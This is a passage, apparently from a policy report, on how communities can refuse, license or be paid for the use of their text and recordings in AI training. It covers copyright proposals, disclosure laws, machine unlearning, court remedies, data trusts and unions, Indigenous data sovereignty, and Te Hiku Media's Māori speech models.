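Scholars and governments have proposed replacements for this patchwork that differ mainly in whether an author can refuse to let developers train on a work. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose adding a new exclusive right, the "learnright", to US copyright law. Developers would need permission to train on a work, so its author could refuse.

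In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no right for authors to refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, to a new body that would pass the money on to creators. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben also proposes charging developers without giving authors a veto, but through a levy on what AI systems produce.

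Pasquale and Haochen Sun combine the two approaches in *Consent and Compensation* (2024). Authors could opt out, and a levy on AI providers would compensate those who stayed in.

| Proposal | Can an author refuse? | Who sets the price? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Yes, in advance | The author, by bargaining | Veto |
| India's compulsory licence | No | Government-appointed committee | Set price |
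| Levy on AI output | No | Lawmakers or a public body | Set price |
| Pasquale and Sun's opt-out | Yes, by objecting | Public body, for those who stay in | Set price until the objection, then veto |

In the earlier example of 1,000 people and one dataset, suppose the developer pays $50 to each person who stays in, and objecting still takes $40 worth of time. The developer then gains $47,500 instead of $95,000, and the 950 who stay in gain $19,000 instead of losing $28,500. The 50 objectors lose $2,000 in total either way, so the combined gain is still $64,500. Payment makes the opt-out fairer to people who don't mind much, but it does almost nothing for an objector who never heard of the dataset and gets $50 for a harm of $2,000.

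India's version would suit a songwriter better than this community. It would pay authors without requiring them to find and sue each developer, but it wouldn't let people keep certain texts out. If payment depends on the amount of text, the community's share would again come to cents per member.

A learnright would belong to whoever wrote the text. The visitor who wrote up the elder's ceremony could license the description to any developer, and the elder would have no right under this law to object. Like copyright, a learnright would presumably protect a particular text and leave the facts in it free to use, so a developer could pay someone to write a new description of the ceremony.

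### How anyone finds out

Disclosure laws give people some chance of learning that a developer has their data. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies may list fewer domains.

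The community's forum would probably be on the list. Suppose it supplied 20 million tokens to a ten-trillion-token corpus drawn from 20 million domains. That is 40 times the average of 500,000 tokens per domain, and most domains are far smaller than the average. A member could search the list for the forum's address in seconds, whereas checking the Chinese registries would mean reading 60 notices a day. The list does not identify individual posts, so the elder would learn only that the developer had crawled the forum.

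The larger problem is that the developer publishes the summary when it puts the model on the market, after training is over. A member who reads it can at best stop the next crawl.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training data. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A developer could plausibly comply by writing that it used "publicly available web pages, some protected by copyright", which would only confirm what the community had already guessed.

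### Taking data back out of a model

The obvious remedy for unlawful training is to train the model again without the data. For pretraining data, this means starting almost from the beginning, even if the developer has saved earlier versions of the model. Developers shuffle their documents, so the community's 30 million words, at 300 words a document, would be 100,000 documents spread across the whole training run. On average, the first would appear about a hundred-thousandth of the way through.

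Developers could plan for deletion with a method called SISA, which divides the data into parts, or shards, and trains a separate model on each, so that deleting one document means retraining only one model. With 20 shards and the community's documents spread at random, every shard would contain some of them, so all 20 models would need retraining. If the developer had put them all into one shard, it would have to repeat only 5% of the work, but it would have to know in advance which group might object. Twenty small models are also usually worse than one large one.

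If the disputed material is a set of example answers used in post-training, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later, much smaller stages. An order to retrain is therefore far more realistic for post-training data than for pretraining data.

The cheaper alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books by briefly training it on versions of the text in which generic words replaced the distinctive ones. The model stopped completing familiar passages. Later tests of such methods have had worse results. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models whose developers had also tried to preserve their general ability kept an average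 of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the models' parameters to four bits, a routine way to save memory, the models kept 83%.

### The case against a retroactive cure

*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer would still be liable, for several separate reasons, even if unlearning worked perfectly and produced a model whose answers were statistically identical to those of a model trained without the disputed works.

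Copyright infringement is complete at the moment of copying, so deleting the files after training may reduce the penalty but does not undo the infringement. The developer also keeps the money it saved and its head start over competitors. A model's weights may themselves be a copy, since they are stored in a stable file from which a machine can sometimes recover the original text. Website terms and licences can restrict use even where copyright allows it, as when a US appeals court enforced a licence on a telephone directory that copyright did not protect.

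Utsunomiya and colleagues answer three objections. Some developers compare training to Google Books, where courts allowed Google to scan books for a search index. The researchers reply that the index sent readers to the books, whereas a model can replace them. Others cite a case that let a games company copy code to understand it, and the researchers reply that the resulting games did not compete with the original work. Others say licensing billions of documents is impossible, and the researchers answer that collecting societies can license in bulk. They also propose reversing the default, so that developers could not train on text without a machine-readable permission.

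The argument about completed copying is the strongest, provided the copying was unlawful. The paper assumes it was, which is a large assumption in the United States, where Alsup found training itself lawful and objected only to the pirated library. For the point about competition, the paper relies on a 2023 opinion in *Ross*, which the same judge revised before ruling against Ross on fair use (Bibas, 2025). The appeal court has since upheld that ruling, so *Ross* is now stronger authority than the opinion the paper cites, though the case is still not about generative AI.

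The argument that a model is a copy has a different problem. The paper assumes perfect unlearning but also relies on the text remaining recoverable. If unlearning made the model's answers identical to those of a clean model, no prompt could draw the text out, and somebody would have to recover it directly from the model's weights. The argument works better against today's flawed unlearning than against perfect unlearning, and it would fail for many models under the London ruling anyway.

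Contract claims are also weaker than the paper suggests. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped its public posts, partly because X was using its terms to create its own private copyright system. When such claims succeed, they belong to the website, so a forum operator could sue over its terms and keep any money it won.

European privacy law contains something close to the cure that the paper rules out. Under the Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, if a developer trains a model on unlawfully processed personal data but makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use. An authority may still fine the developer for the original processing. If the model retains personal data, the authority may order the developer to erase the training data or even the model.

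### Does a late veto become a claim for money?

The paper shows that liability continues after a model is trained. A community that wanted its recordings left out also needs to know what a court would order if it won, and past cases make that fairly clear.

| Case | What the defendant had to do | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (settlement, 2026) | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files | Anthropic kept its models |
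| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (appeal, 2026) | Face liability for copying the headnotes | Ross had closed its product in 2021 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025, open to appeal) | Stop reproducing nine lyrics, in the model and in its answers, and pay damages | The court did not order its destruction |
| Hangzhou Ultraman case (2024) | Stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan | The case concerned users' add-on models |
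| Everalbum (US regulator, 2021) | Delete photos and the models built from them | The company had to delete them |

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused it of misleading customers, and the settlement required it to delete the resulting models. The FTC has obtained similar orders in a few other cases. These cases involved fairly small models, and the companies had deceived people about the data used to train them. No court or regulator appears to have ordered the destruction of a large general-purpose language model, although the New York Times asked for this when it sued OpenAI.

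It is mostly true for copyright that a veto after training becomes a claim for money. Judges have a reason to prefer money, because the power to force retraining can be worth far more to the owner than the text itself. Suppose a university mistakenly trains a model on a community's text, which adds $20,000 to the model's value. Before training, the university would have paid up to $20,000 for a licence and otherwise left the text out. Afterwards, if the community could force a new training run that costs $2 million, the university would pay nearly $2 million to avoid it, about a hundred times the value of the text. Since 2006, when the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case whose approach courts also apply to copyright, American judges have not automatically granted an injunction to everyone who proves infringement.

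But developers know this. If a licence costs $100,000, damages would be $200,000, and the chance that someone discovers the copying and wins in court is one in five, then copying without permission costs $40,000 on average. Damages would have to exceed $500,000 before the licence was cheaper. Utsunomiya and colleagues make this argument about deterrence and conclude that remedies must sometimes apply to the model itself. That seems right for deliberate copying, where the developer caused its own problem, but much too harsh for the university's mistake.

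A money claim also depends on a loss that the law recognises. Each book in the $1.5 billion class had a market and a registration number. The community's loss is that a model can now describe a private ceremony, and most courts would have trouble valuing that. The community may therefore lose its veto and get almost no money in its place.

### The forum posts and the Wikipedia articles

The two kinds of text fare differently, mainly because of permissions that people gave long before anyone thought of AI.

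A forum user normally keeps the copyright in her posts, but the terms she accepted on joining probably give the operator a broad licence, often including the right to license others. If so, a developer that buys the posts from the operator, as Google did from Reddit, has permission, and she cannot use her copyright to stop it. She can still object under the GDPR, because the operator's terms cannot remove that right. A neighbour she wrote about can object too. The community as a whole holds neither the copyright nor the right to object. The operator has the most effective control, since it can change robots.txt for the whole forum, so members may do best to put pressure on it.

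Wikipedia's contributors also keep their copyright, but they publish under a Creative Commons licence that they can't later withdraw. It lets anyone reuse the text, commercially or otherwise, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether training triggers those conditions, and a model cannot realistically credit every article behind an answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, told the court in the OpenAI case that training was likely fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Members who never wanted an article about the ceremony have no copyright claim, because somebody else wrote it. A living person named in the article can at least object to the developer's use of their personal data.

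Both laws apply to any stage of training in which a developer copies the text. Neither covers example answers that the developer writes itself, unless they copy protected text or contain personal data. So members of the community can individually refuse in advance to some extent, and might collect a little money afterwards, but neither law gives them a part in decisions about the model.

Experiments would have to show whether leaving out the text would change the model's values. Copyright is poorly suited to the community's second wish, an accurate description of its customs, because it controls wording and leaves anyone free to repeat the claims, including false ones. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, so the elder could demand that a developer fix a false statement about him, but not one about the spring festival. To correct that, members would do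 better to edit the Wikipedia article, as its open licence allows, using published sources and before the next crawl.

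## Check whether a trust or union can act for the group

Copyright and privacy law leave the community with thousands of small rights, each held by one person who probably won't use it. One remedy is to transfer them all to someone whose job is to use them. The best-known proposal, *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) by legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, would adapt the trust, which English courts have recognised for almost 700 years.

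### How a data trust would work

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds assets such as land or shares and must manage them for other people, the beneficiaries. Crusaders needed this arrangement because they signed their land over to someone before they left, and the ordinary courts gave them no remedy if that person kept it.

In a data trust, members would hand over their legal rights, while the data could stay where it is. Under the GDPR, these include the rights to see what a company holds about them, to move it elsewhere and sometimes to have it erased. Instead of reading each website's terms, a member would tell the site which trust she belonged to, and the terms her trustee had negotiated would apply.

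The trustee owes the members undivided loyalty, which is much stricter than a duty of reasonable care. Trustees can earn a fee but may not profit from the position in any other way. If a member sues, the trustee has to prove that it served the members' interests. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company with a business interest in people's data could not be their trustee, just as a doctor should not profit from the drugs she prescribes. That counts against the Chinese proposal to make the firm that processes the data the trustee.

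Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms, so that people can choose. One might favour medical research, another might seek the highest income, and a third might refuse almost everything. Members could switch whenever their views changed. Switching depends on companies handing over or erasing data on demand, which the GDPR requires only in some circumstances. Leaving is also difficult when several people appear in the same recording.

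They also worry that only people who already understand data would join. One answer is to enrol everybody in a publicly funded default trust and make it easy to leave, as some countries do with pensions. They are cautious about this idea because it is paternalistic.

For an affected group, the most useful feature of a data trust is that its beneficiaries need not be the people who supplied the data. Delacroix and Lawrence give the example of a parent who puts genetic data in trust for her children. The community's broadcasters could likewise put their rights in trust for everyone, including the teenager who supplied nothing. None of the rights covered so far gives her a comparable position.

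The main legal gap is that people cannot yet transfer the relevant GDPR rights to a trustee. Article 80 lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. It does not mention the rights to access, move or erase data, or the right to object, which the community would probably use most. Delacroix and Lawrence think national lawmakers could fill the gap without breaching EU law.

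### Other bodies that go by the same name

Many organisations that call themselves data trusts are not legal trusts. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, defined a data trust as any "legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which does not require a legal trustee. The ODI acknowledges in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* that people sometimes use one term for different approaches.

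In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and usually have one vote each, so they can replace its managers. *Empowering Artists, Songwriters & Musicians in a Data Cooperative* (2019) compares such a body to a credit union and would have it owe its members fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty like a trustee's). A trust can work more like a cooperative if its terms oblige the trustees to consult the members. A data union is defined by its purpose of bargaining as a group, and it may be either a trust or a cooperative. A state-licensed intermediary is usually a company that connects suppliers and buyers of data, and its basic duty is to stay neutral between them.

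The practical difference for the community is how members can respond when they dislike what the managers do. Members of a cooperative can vote the managers out, and beneficiaries of a trust can sue them. Customers of an intermediary can take their data elsewhere, but that doesn't remove copies others have already made.

### Can a trust hold data at all?

A legal report that the ODI commissioned in 2019 concluded that data is not property and so cannot be the subject of a trust. Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, accept that data is not property. English judges have long held that information is not property, because anyone who hears it can know it. But a trust can hold almost any right that has economic value, including a right of access to a database.

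In *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the trusts lawyer Ben McFarlane argues that something can fail to be property for one legal purpose and still qualify for another. McFarlane's example is a solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account. The solicitor owns no particular banknotes and has only a right to be paid by the bank, but holds that right in trust for the clients. McFarlane compares a data trustee to the trustee who acts for thousands of bondholders against one borrower, but calls it a big "if" whether people can assign their GDPR rights.

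The reply seems right, and it makes the debate less important for the radio archive than for the forum. A trust can hold the copyright in the recordings, the performers' rights of the people who spoke or sang, and ownership of the tapes. The "if" applies to the forum, because its users would need to transfer privacy rights. Nobody has a right in the fact that the ceremony takes place, so there is no right to put in trust.

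The legal scholar João Marinotti makes a broader objection in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*. He argues that "data" can mean information in general, personal information, digital files, trade secrets or AI-generated text, and that each needs its own rules. He adds that American trust law does not allow a general data trust. Since creating one would require new legislation, legislators should compare trusts with every other scheme that would too.

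This is a strong argument against a single trust for all of the community's own material. That material includes copyrighted recordings, posts that identify neighbours, and tractor readings, and a trustee would have different powers over each. The argument is much weaker against a trust whose founding document lists the specific rights it holds.

American lawyers have suggested ways round the problem. Houser and Bagby (2023) propose building data trusts from bundles of contracts, though a contract does not normally bind a developer who never signed it. The Laboratorium (2022), legal scholar James Grimmelmann's blog, outlines a theory that anyone who controls at least one copy of some data possesses it and can sue people who interfere. This would protect the archive's tapes, but it might not stop a developer from copying a public web page, because that leaves the owner's copy untouched.

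Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 makes it easier for courts to treat digital assets as property, but it does not settle the matter either. A former Law Commissioner quoted in Edwin Coe's *Key Takeaways Digital Assets Roundtable* (2026), a law firm's event report, says the key quality is a single point of control. A sound file lacks this quality if a thousand people can hold it at once.

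### What people have tried

In 2018 and 2019, the ODI ran three pilots with the British government, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data from Greenwich in London. They were short design exercises among organisations, and the people the data described had little part in them. Afterwards, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute called trust law "inappropriate" and recommended further work on corporate structures. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, stayed closer to the original idea of having trustees exercise members' rights. It later funded pilots on birth and childhood data in Scotland, GP records and the English port of Brixham. The GP pilot is the most relevant because it explored whether patients who had refused to share their records might agree if trustees controlled access.

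A project with British choirs is the closest test for AI training. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs singing a specially composed songbook, and trained models on the recordings for a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a data steward explained the training over Zoom to singers, who then answered a survey and voted anonymously on possible licence terms.

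Only 4% of the singers were uncomfortable with the artists training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single opt-out would not have captured this difference. The singers also cared more about the group than about themselves, since 92% wanted credit for their choir and 34% wanted individual credit.

The vote is weaker evidence than the survey because only 37 of the hundreds of singers took part. But the survey told singers that their recordings "will be used to train an AI model", so by then they were choosing terms for later uses. They had already agreed to sing for the project, which probably explains much of the 4%.

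Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "trust" in quotation marks in its title, and the legal structure it describes was a company, Serpentine LLC. Under the plan, singers would sign a contract, based on their performers' rights, that set permitted uses, security, credit and pay. Soloists, whose voices identify them, could also authorise the company to exercise their privacy rights. This partly avoids the gap in Article 80, because the soloist keeps her rights and the company acts only on her instructions.

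Ding and colleagues recommend that any release use a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, bars commercial use and applies the same terms to anything derived from the data. This type of licence is designed for publication, but two of the three groups of voters opposed public sharing. Once the recordings were online, the EU's research exception would also apply to them, whatever the singers wanted. The company's other option, approving each user and signing a contract with them, would keep the veto.

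Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, is a marketplace for communities that already have a dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that it hosts hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages, including Romansh newspapers. Contributors can share data openly, limit it to research or certain countries, or charge for it. The collective takes no share of their fees, and downloaders pay a separate platform fee. It reviews every organisation and dataset, so the cousin with the old cassette would probably have to show that he holds the rights to the recording. The community's archive can use the platform to refuse a buyer, but each contributor sets terms alone, so other communities would not be refusing with it.

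Data unions for individuals are at an earlier stage. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes the First International Data Union, whose founders want members to control what chatbots learn about them from conversations. Nesta is sympathetic but expects high administrative costs and trouble keeping members involved. It also describes a "cold start" problem, in which a union with few members has little to offer buyers or potential members.

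| Scheme | Who can refuse | Money | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODI pilots | Nobody yet, as the pilots only produced designs | Government | Finished in 2019 |
| Data Trusts Initiative pilots | Trustees, in the planned designs | Grants | Finished as pilots |
| Choral dataset | The company, under the singers' contracts | Arts and research funding | White paper published in February 2025 |
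| Mozilla Data Collective | Each dataset's owner, request by request | $10 million from the Mozilla Foundation, plus platform fees | Operating in June 2026, with its payment system still to come |
| First International Data Union | Members, through the union | No known sales of members' data | Founded in 2025 |

None of these bodies appears to have publicly turned down a major AI developer or forced one to change a model. They may be too new to have done so, although the ODI pilots finished more than seven years ago.

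### Licensed intermediaries in the European Union

EU law regulates businesses that connect people who have data with people who want it, though it does not create data trusts. Since September 2023, the Data Governance Act has required these intermediaries to notify a national authority before they start. They must run the service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for their own purposes. If they help individuals exercise their rights, they must act in those individuals' best interests. The Act also covers data cooperatives.

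These rules would suit the farmers, because a company that pools readings from 2,000 tractors could not train its own yield model on them and compete with the members. But the Act excludes services that focus on copyrighted content, so it probably would not cover a body that licenses the radio recordings.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make registration voluntary and relax the requirement for a separate legal entity. The Commission considers the present rules too heavy for a young market, and few companies have registered. The change would hurt people who assume that every data pool follows the rules, because an unregistered company could both sell the farmers' readings and train on them if its contract allowed it. Farmers would have to check the register to know whether the rules applied to a company.

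### Turning vetoes into bargaining power

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) notes that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero. It proposes that trusted representatives pool information and negotiate over permitted uses, reporting and pay. Merges showed how owners of copyrights and patents do something similar for money, but here the group could also bargain over how the developer builds the model.

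Suppose 500 former broadcasters each control the rights to ten of the archive's 5,000 hours, and a company wants the recordings for a voice assistant. The full set is worth €500,000 to the company, and 4,990 hours are worth €499,900. A broadcaster who bargains alone can get at most €100, because that is all the company loses if she refuses. If all 500 bargain separately, they can get at most €50,000 in total. If one trustee can withhold everything, the company gets no recordings without a deal, so the group can get up to €500,000.

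It falls again if the company has a substitute. If new speakers could record equally good material for €200,000, the company will not pay the trustee more than that. For a general chatbot, the substitute is often text that another model has written. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar warned in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) that such text would weaken the bargaining power of people who supply data, and developers now use a great deal of it. Speakers of small languages probably lose bargaining power more slowly, because a model that writes a language badly cannot produce good training text in it.

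Members who break away do even more damage. Suppose the trustee gets the full €200,000, or €400 for each broadcaster, and that any 1,000 hours would give the company €400,000 of the value. The company could instead offer 100 broadcasters €500 each to leave the trust, and get its 1,000 hours for €50,000. The other 4,000 hours would add only €100,000 of value, so the remaining 400 broadcasters could get at most €250 each. The company would save at least €50,000, and those who left would each get €100 more than if everyone had stayed. Their contracts would also have none of the conditions the trustee wanted.

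A trust can prevent this by requiring members to hand over their rights for a fixed period. But Delacroix and Lawrence want members to be able to leave for a competing trust, which would protect them from a bad trustee. It would also weaken a good trustee, because if five trusts each held 1,000 hours, the company could make them compete to offer it the best terms.

Competition law can also weaken a group's bargaining position, because sellers who agree on a common price may be breaking it. In 1979, the US Supreme Court declined to treat the joint licences of music societies such as ASCAP as automatically illegal, partly because songwriters could still license their songs individually. But that freedom also lets a buyer weaken a group by making separate deals with its members. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to declare that collective bargaining over data does not violate antitrust law,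 though they concede in a footnote that organised sellers could themselves become a harmful cartel. That danger is remote for a community of 50,000, but less so for an alliance of the largest publishers.

Somebody also has to pay the trustee. The $4,000 that the community's text might earn from a $1 billion fund would not pay for a part-time lawyer for long. Grants can cover the initial costs, as they did for the choirs. A trust that depends on licence fees has a reason to grant more licences, even if no trustee profits personally, although the community set it up partly to refuse them.

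### A national trust for training data

To solve the problem of scale, Chan and colleagues propose that the state create one trust for the whole public. It would collect text from the web and preference judgments from paid workers, and license both to commercial developers. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue and accept audits and limits on how they release their models. The money could support artists and others whose work the models draw on.

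The trust would need to check that developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of questions and answers in the data, so that only a model trained on it would give the planted answers. The developer would also hand over versions of the model saved during training, and the trust would repeat some of the training steps between them to check that they produced the next version. Finally, the trust would compare the model on sale with the one it had tested. Chan and colleagues admit that no known method for planting answers may meet all their requirements, and that the checks would cost a lot. Regulation could require developers to get the trust's permission, but no country appears to have tried this.

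The trust would help an affected group by covering preference judgments, which most data rights miss, and by auditing the finished model. But its duty would be to the public. In a country of 50 million, the community is one person in every thousand, and trustees could license its forum posts without breaching that duty because the revenue benefits everyone else. Chan and colleagues want marginalised communities on the panel that oversees what to exclude, which would give the community a say there but no veto. They also fear that companies would lobby the trust or buy off data holders, and that a government could pressure it by controlling its budget. They suggest funding it from developers' revenue, but that would make it depend on the industry it supervises.

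### The radio archive in trust

Suppose the radio station is in England and gives a community trust its 5,000 hours of recordings, along with the tapes and the copyright. The broadcasters also give the trust their performers' rights.

The trustees can then act for the group, but English law makes the founders choose who can hold the trustees to account. In a private trust, the beneficiaries can sue, and the founders could name the elder and the teenager as beneficiaries. But the class of beneficiaries has to be clear and manageable. In 1986, an English court rejected a trust for the 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because there were too many of them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept 50,000 speakers of a language. A charitable trust for education or culture avoids that problem, but Lau and colleagues explain that the people who benefit cannot enforce it, because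 that is the role of the Attorney General or a charity regulator.

The trust's rights cover the recordings at any stage of training, as long as the tapes stay offline. They do not cover the forum posts, the Wikipedia articles or answers that the developer writes itself. The founding document can forbid the trustees from licensing the ceremony tapes, which is the closest option so far to the ban on transfer that the community might vote for.

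A company building a general chatbot doesn't need the archive, so if the trustees ask for a say in the example answers, it will probably refuse and learn about the community from the web. The company with the voice assistant would have to spend €200,000 on new recordings, so it will accept terms that cost less than that. The trustees don't have to take all of this in cash. If a members' test panel costs the company €60,000 and 2,000 example answers by native speakers cost another €60,000, the trustees can still ask for a fee of up to €80,000. A trust set up to maximise income would have skipped the panel, so the purpose in the founding document matters as much as the trustees' skill.

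The contract can also cover what happens after training, for instance by requiring the company to withdraw the model if it breaks the terms. Keith Porcaro suggests in *In trust, data* that trust law could support a data licence that lets beneficiaries recover anything a user makes from the data without authority. That could include a model, but courts would have to agree, and they have been reluctant to order similar remedies in copyright cases.

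The recordings would have little influence on the values of a general model. Transcribed in full, they come to about 60 million tokens, or six in every million of a ten-trillion-token corpus. The conditions on example answers and testing are more likely to have an effect, and the trust can do some testing without a deal. Vincent and colleagues point out that information a model has never seen is useful for testing it. The trustees could write questions from the unpublished tapes, put them to every chatbot on the market and publish the results. A company whose chatbot gets the spring festival wrong could ignore the results, but schools and clinics might consider them when choosing a chatbot.

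## Check whether the community itself can hold the right

The English trust had a say over the recordings only because a radio station and its broadcasters handed over their rights. Many Indigenous peoples, by contrast, hold that knowledge and data about a people belong to that people from the beginning, whoever made the recording, so nobody has to transfer rights to them. This claim is called Indigenous data sovereignty.

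The best-known text supporting a community-held right is Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). It recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. This right belongs to peoples as groups, unlike rights under copyright and the GDPR. But the declaration is not a treaty, and in most countries a people cannot sue an AI company for ignoring it.

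New Zealand goes further than most countries in recognising community rights. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over *taonga* (treasures), and the law recognises the Māori language as a taonga. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the national forum of tribal leaders sees data as a taonga too. But the country has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

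### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after decades of research that ignored their interests. Ownership means that information about a community belongs to it collectively, much as private information belongs to a person. Control covers how others collect and use the information, and access means the community can get it wherever it is held. Possession is physical custody of the data, which makes the other three much easier to defend.

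OCAP is a set of principles, not a statute. FNIGC (2022), the First Nations body that looks after the principles, calls them a tool for asserting an inherent right. FNIGC has held a trademark on the name since 2015, which helps against a consultant who misuses the label but not against misuse of data. The principles gain legal force when somebody writes them into something binding. A First Nation can do this through its own laws and policies, as ARMA Magazine's *Respecting First Nations Data Sovereignty in Records and Information Management* describes, and a university can do it in a research agreement. A developer that crawls a First Nation's website has signed no agreement, and a court in another country would probably not apply the First Nation's law to it.

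The CARE principles, an international set dating from 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the open-science movement, which asks researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but focuses much less on the people the data describes. CARE has no legal force of its own.

Indigenous communities also use digital labels that state their conditions for using cultural material in public collections. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that nobody can enforce the labels in court, though they help institutions that want to behave well.

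### How Te Hiku Media built its speech models

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has the closest real counterpart to the invented community's archive. Five tribes collectively own the station. It has recorded speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990, and a 2013 meeting of elders and native speakers led it to go digital. The station built its own website for the archive because Facebook or YouTube would have gained broad rights to use whatever it uploaded.

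The archive needed transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to write them. Te Hiku instead asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which many learners could do, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours. The team used them to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, which reached 86% accuracy.

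*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data then grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%.

The team held back one of the later versions even though it had a lower error rate. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had still written the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes split such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is meaningless. The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data. It did not release the model until about 90 more hours of regional speech and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language data had fixed the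 fault. A different error, a mix-up between two short grammatical words, did not delay release because the sentences still made sense.

Two or three language specialists had a real say over what the model learned, because their objection could stop a release. A developer elsewhere would most likely have released the model because of its lower error rate.

### What the licence allows

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of its data. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), explains that the Kaitiakitanga licence puts data and tools under *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols) and returns any benefit to the people the data came from. The licence has several versions for different products.

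| Material | What the licence allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Archive and datasets | Access on request, which Te Hiku decides under tikanga | Open release |
| Papa Reo, the speech service for other software | Use by parties that sign a binding agreement | Surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, anything contrary to Māori data sovereignty |
| Kaituhi, the transcription tool | Transcribing one's own recordings, over which the uploader stays guardian | Building Māori datasets and language models |
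| Rongo, the pronunciation app | Te Hiku may use learners' voices to improve its models | Purposes that conflict with the licence's values or don't serve the language |

Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori audio through Te Hiku's service, keep the transcripts and train a competing model on them.

Te Hiku Media also describes its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* as a living document that will change as the station sees fit. That suits a guardian whose elders may change their minds, but a company about to spend millions on a product would want stable terms. Contributors also have to trust the people who will rewrite the license.

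Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that Te Hiku turned down several companies that asked for its data. Te Hiku's leaders objected when Duolingo wanted Māori data for lessons it could sell to Māori learners. Keoni Mahelona, the station's technology chief, compared it to "taking our land and selling it back to us". By 2022 no other organisation had used the data licence, though Te Hiku had helped a Cook Islands researcher train a model for a related language. That model reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands speech, because it started from the Māori data.

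Te Hiku has also faced conditions on data it wanted to use. When New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), agreed to supply old recordings, it required that nobody profit from the access, that the recordings had already been broadcast without restrictions, and that Te Hiku reuse them only as agreed. RNZ also asked for a review of how well the tools handled dialect and names no longer in use.

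### When a company collects the language elsewhere

None of this bound OpenAI. In September 2022 it released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, about one hour in 500 and more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their ten days. Te Hiku's team asked publicly where the data came from and who had given permission. OpenAI has kept the dataset private.

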